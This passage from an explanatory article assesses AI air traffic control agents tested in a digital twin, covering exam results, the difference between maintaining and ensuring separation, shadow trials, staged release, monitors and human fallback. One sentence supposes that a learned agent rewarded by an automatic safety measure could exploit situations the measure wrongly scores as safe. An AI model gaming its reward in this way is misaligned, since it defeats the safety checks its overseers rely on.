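The exam for agents covers four of the course's six areas of competence: safety (keeping aircraft apart), controlling (giving effective instructions), planning (anticipating future traffic) and coordination (handing aircraft over as agreed). The researchers left out human factors, such as resilience after mistakes. They also left out communication, because agents send instructions through software instead of by radio. The exam therefore can't show whether an agent could manage a busy radio frequency.

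Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors watched and wrote a report on each run, and a certified assessor used the reports to grade the agent as satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each of four areas. An agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass, but there is no fixed number of permitted mistakes.

Two agents have taken the exam, and neither is a learned system. Hawk follows rules its developers drew from interviews with controllers and training materials. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths that meet a set of requirements.

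| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four areas |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers made the agreed exit conditions a strict requirement of the search. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft entered the next sector at the wrong height. Its developers changed the rules, and in August every aircraft left at the agreed height. They also made Hawk detect conflicts earlier, which improved its planning.

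Human examiners can assess qualities that are hard to reduce to a number, but their grades are partly a matter of opinion. In a separate check, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The instructors agreed far more than they would by chance and were as consistent about agents as about trainees, but a single instructor's grade is still rather uncertain.

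The exam also becomes less informative if developers fix the faults an assessor found and then repeat the same exercises, because the agent may have improved only on those exercises. The college has twelve versions of the exam, so developers could avoid this by using a new version each time.

An exam designed for people may also be too easy for a machine in unexpected ways. Examiners can assume that a trainee who handles three exercises well will understand a fourth that looks slightly different, but they have much less reason to assume this about a program.

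### Why keeping aircraft apart was not enough

Neither agent let two aircraft come too close, yet both failed on safety. Controllers have to *ensure* separation as well as *maintain* it. Maintaining separation means keeping aircraft far enough apart, while ensuring it means that they would stay far enough apart even if the controller gave no further instructions, for any reasonable variation in wind and pilot behaviour.

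Let $x_t$ be the traffic at time $t$ and $S$ the set of situations in which all aircraft are far enough apart. Let $W$ be the set of plausible winds, pilot delays and other disturbances. If the controller gives no instructions after time $t$ and the disturbances are $w$, the traffic at a later time $s$ is $x_s(t,w)$. Then

$$\text{maintained:}\quad x_t \in S \;\text{ for all } t,$$

$$\text{ensured:}\quad x_s(t,w) \in S \;\text{ for all } t,\; s \ge t \text{ and } w \in W.$$

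A controller who ensures separation also maintains it, as setting $s = t$ shows, but the reverse isn't true. Counting only actual losses of separation therefore relaxes the task.

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, 35 miles apart, each at 450 knots, so the distance between them shrinks by 15 miles per minute. An agent plans to turn one of them a minute from now, and if it does, they pass safely. But if the radio frequency is busy or the agent's computer crashes, the aircraft will be within 5 miles of each other in two minutes. A controller who ensures separation would already have turned one of them or put them at different heights.

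The assessor found six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction. Falcon also failed to ensure safety in several situations. Seven lapses in technique are strong evidence that an agent is unsafe, even though such lapses rarely lead to an incident during a short test. If each of Hawk's lapses had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of separation, the chance of seeing even one loss would be about 0.7%. Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is safe.

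The twin also has an automatic measure of whether an agent ensures separation. The measure projects each aircraft's path, assuming no further instructions, and allows a wide margin for uncertainty. Such a measure could serve as a reward for a learned agent, although the agent might then find situations that the measure wrongly counts as safe.

### The learned agents and the live trials

Pepper and colleagues say that researchers have used the twin to develop five mature agents, including some that use reinforcement learning. They report exam results only for the rule-based and optimising agents. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents an assurance case for a learned Bluebird agent that advises a controller, but the supervised trial it describes is hypothetical.

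The published training of Bluebird's learned agents is much simpler than the exam. Carvell and colleagues used an artificial sector and made the following simplifications, any of which could leave a gap in what an agent learns:

| Simplification | What an agent might not learn |
|---|---|
| At most two aircraft | Solving one conflict can create another. Two aircraft form one pair, but twelve form 66. |
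| Every aircraft is a Boeing 757-300 | Aircraft of different types fly and climb at different speeds. |
| All aircraft stay at 30,000 feet when an agent controls their direction | A controller can separate aircraft by height. |
| Only one aircraft is present when an agent controls height | An aircraft may have to climb or descend through another's level. |

None of these is obviously harmless, and none makes the task harder, so an assurance case would need separate evidence about each. Carvell and colleagues present the work as a foundation for more realistic training, not as a system ready for use.

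The project also planned live trials for 2026 in which an agent would receive current traffic data and control simulated copies of the aircraft. The researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled one layer of airspace above London while human controllers directed the layer above it. Aerospace America reported, without giving figures, that the Turing Institute called the results promising.

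The live trials don't appear to have produced public results as of early October 2026. NATS's March update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), reports two prizes for the project but no trial results. In August, Stuff's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026) still described the twin and the assurance framework as under development.

### What regulators ask for

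The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles allows manufacturers to use simulated tests as evidence, provided they show the simulator is credible. The assessment covers what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what its users need to know, and whether it suits the intended tests. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving list the same five properties. Under NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, engineers rate a model on factors such as validation and the quality of its input data, and report the ratings with the model's results so that decision-makers know how far to trust the results.

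These rules mainly concern the simulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published draft guidance on the machine-learning system itself. According to Keane and colleagues, EASA asks developers to define the system's operating conditions and show that their data cover those conditions. It also asks them to test the system on separate data, measure the uncertainty of its predictions, and make it alert users when they should no longer trust its output.

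EASA distinguishes systems that assist people (level 1), systems that work with them as a team (level 2) and systems with more advanced automation (level 3). The guidance that Keane and colleagues follow covers only the first two levels, but they place Bluebird's agents between levels 2 and 3. Developers of an agent that controls traffic largely by itself would therefore have to make part of the safety argument without detailed guidance. As of January 2026, Pepper and colleagues had also found no detailed published standards for digital twins or machine-learning models in air traffic management.

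EASA's guidance and a plan from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both treat learning that continues during use as incompatible with current certification. An approval covers the system as engineers tested it, and further learning may change how it behaves.

All of these approaches judge a simulator for a particular use, so regulators can learn little from a single accuracy figure. CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) quotes the head of the FAA as saying that digital twins from three companies represent American airspace at "about a 96% confidence level". He didn't explain what the figure measures. If it meant that a twin simulates each aircraft correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, the twin would get all twelve aircraft in an exercise right only $0.96^{12} \approx 61\%$ of the time. That might be good enough for predicting delays but not for testing whether an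 agent keeps aircraft apart.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a system receives live data and makes decisions, but nobody carries them out. Bluebird's design sends flight data out of the control centre and allows nothing back in, so an error by the agent can't affect a real aircraft.

This is a good test of what simulators often idealise. Live data can arrive late, contain errors or be incomplete. An agent may also be too slow. In an account of Bluebird's first trials published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, the researchers blamed one agent's trouble on processing power, not on its method. They see this as encouraging, because faster code is easier to produce than a new design. The delay is still a failure, because a good instruction is useless if it comes too late. A simulator that pauses while the agent computes would hide the fault.

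Shadow operation can't show how real aircraft would respond to the agent, because they follow the human controllers' instructions. Suppose the agent turns an aircraft left while the controller on duty leaves it on course. From then on, the simulated traffic differs from the real traffic, and the rest of the test depends on the twin's predictions. The researchers could reset the simulated aircraft to their real positions every few minutes, but then the agent would never face the long-term results of its decisions. Open-loop tests of driving systems have the same weakness. Aircraft in neighbouring sectors also follow the real controllers' decisions and don't react to what the agent does.

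The other drawback is that shadowing takes a long time. An agent that shadows one sector day and night for a year collects 8,760 hours. If it doesn't fail in that time, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in about 2,900 hours. Shadowing ten sectors at once for a year without a failure lowers that limit to about one in 29,000 hours, assuming that the sectors are similar and failures are independent. The agent has to stay unchanged during the year, since a revised version needs new evidence.

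### Staged release

Staged release starts with a use in which mistakes matter little and gives the system more responsibility as evidence accumulates. In January, NATS (2026) announced the first use of its twin technology outside research, which was to select trainee controllers. IBTimes UK reported a plan to follow the agents' shadow trials with several years of trials alongside people before anyone considers a computer-controlled system.

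In September 2026, the FAA began a staged release of SMART, a tool that predicts traffic and weather and suggests changes to routes and schedules, but doesn't keep aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the release is starting with three airports around Washington, and that staff are supposed to review every suggestion before acting on it.

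People in the first region face the risk before the evidence is complete. A congressman whose district includes one of the airports objected to his constituents being used as "guinea pigs", according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). The company that makes the tool replied that people still make every decision. That is a fair reply as long as reviewers have the time and knowledge to reject bad suggestions. But the controllers' union said it had no part in designing or testing the tool and so couldn't say how it would affect its members, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

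Success with human reviewers is also weak evidence that a system can work without them, because reviewers simplify the task by catching many of the mistakes. Suppose reviewers stop 90% of a system's bad suggestions, and 2 bad ones still get through for every 1,000 suggestions it makes. Without reviewers, 20 would get through. Engineers deciding whether to remove the reviewers should therefore count the suggestions that reviewers rejected as well as the mistakes that reached an aircraft.

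Liu, Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026 on systems that schedule work in factories and elsewhere. They argue that better performance by a model doesn't by itself justify giving it more authority to release decisions. Some of these systems leave control of the schedule to conventional optimisation software, some give it to a learned model, and some divide it between the two. The review treats these as alternative designs, not stages of maturity. An air traffic system that only advises controllers could likewise be a permanent design rather than a step towards full automation.

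### Monitors and fallback control

A monitor checks for conditions that engineers did not test. Keane and colleagues suggest grouping past flight data into clusters and drawing a boundary around each. The twin would alert the agent when live traffic falls outside all the boundaries, and the agent might then hand control back to a person. Clusters are better than separate checks on each quantity because they can reveal a new combination of familiar conditions, such as strong wind with heavy traffic.

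A monitor can only check what somebody has chosen to measure. If the data don't include pilot fatigue, unusually slow responses may go unnoticed until they affect an aircraft's path. In the network-defence trial, one machine was missing software, and a monitor would have detected this only if it had checked that every sensor was present.

In the earlier calculation, the failure rate in use was at most 13 in 10,000 hours. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of the hours outside the tested conditions and hands control to a person, who fails after 1% of these sudden handovers. The failure rate is then at most about 3.6 in 10,000 hours.

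False alarms reduce this benefit. If the monitor gives a false alarm in 2% of normal hours, only about 1 alarm in 20 is genuine. Each false alarm causes an unnecessary handover with the same 1% risk, which raises the limit to about 5.5 in 10,000. People may also start to ignore the alarms, and then the monitor protects them less than the calculation suggests. A stricter monitor detects more unfamiliar conditions but usually gives more false alarms.

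Fallback control works only if a controller has time to take over. In the example of the two aircraft flying towards each other, a controller who receives no warning has two minutes to understand the situation and act. If the agent had ensured separation, its earlier instructions would keep the aircraft apart during the takeover. Ensuring separation therefore helps make fallback possible, and an agent that fails on safety in the Bluebird exam would also be harder to replace in an emergency.

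A person who rarely controls traffic may lose the skill needed to take over. Employers can reduce this risk by scheduling regular periods of manual control, but the agent then saves less work. A simpler automatic fallback doesn't need practice, but engineers have to test it in the unfamiliar conditions that make the main system hand over.

### Whether a simulator has to be fully realistic

These arguments may still succeed even though no simulator will reproduce air traffic completely. Keane and colleagues accept that some errors, such as those in the wind data, cannot be removed.

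An assurance case can still rely on tests in a simplified task if it shows, for each difference from the real task, that the difference is harmless, that the simplified task was at least as demanding in that respect, or that the system won't operate where the difference matters. If engineers can't predict the wind exactly, they can test with a wider range of winds than ever occurs in the sector. If the twin can't simulate holding patterns, a person can take over before an aircraft needs one.

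More realism can weaken the evidence by slowing the tests, so that fewer can be run in the same time. Bluebird's twin runs up to 200 times as fast as real time for the simplest exercises, about 50 times for a single sector and about 10 times for the whole London area. At those speeds, simulating 10,000 hours takes 50, 200 or 1,000 hours of computing. For rare failures within one sector, many tests of that sector may be more useful than a few tests of the whole area.

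The harder objection is that engineers can't show that a difference between the simplified task and the real one is harmless if they haven't noticed it. Shadow operation and staged release help because they run the system in real conditions, which include the details nobody thought of. But they mainly find common problems, and a condition that arises once in ten years probably won't arise in a one-year trial.

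Human controllers also train on imperfect simulators and then face situations they weren't prepared for, so it would be unreasonable to demand certainty from an automated system. However, ten copies of one agent would probably misunderstand a new situation in the same way at the same time, which is unlikely with ten human controllers. Ten people would then have to take over at once.
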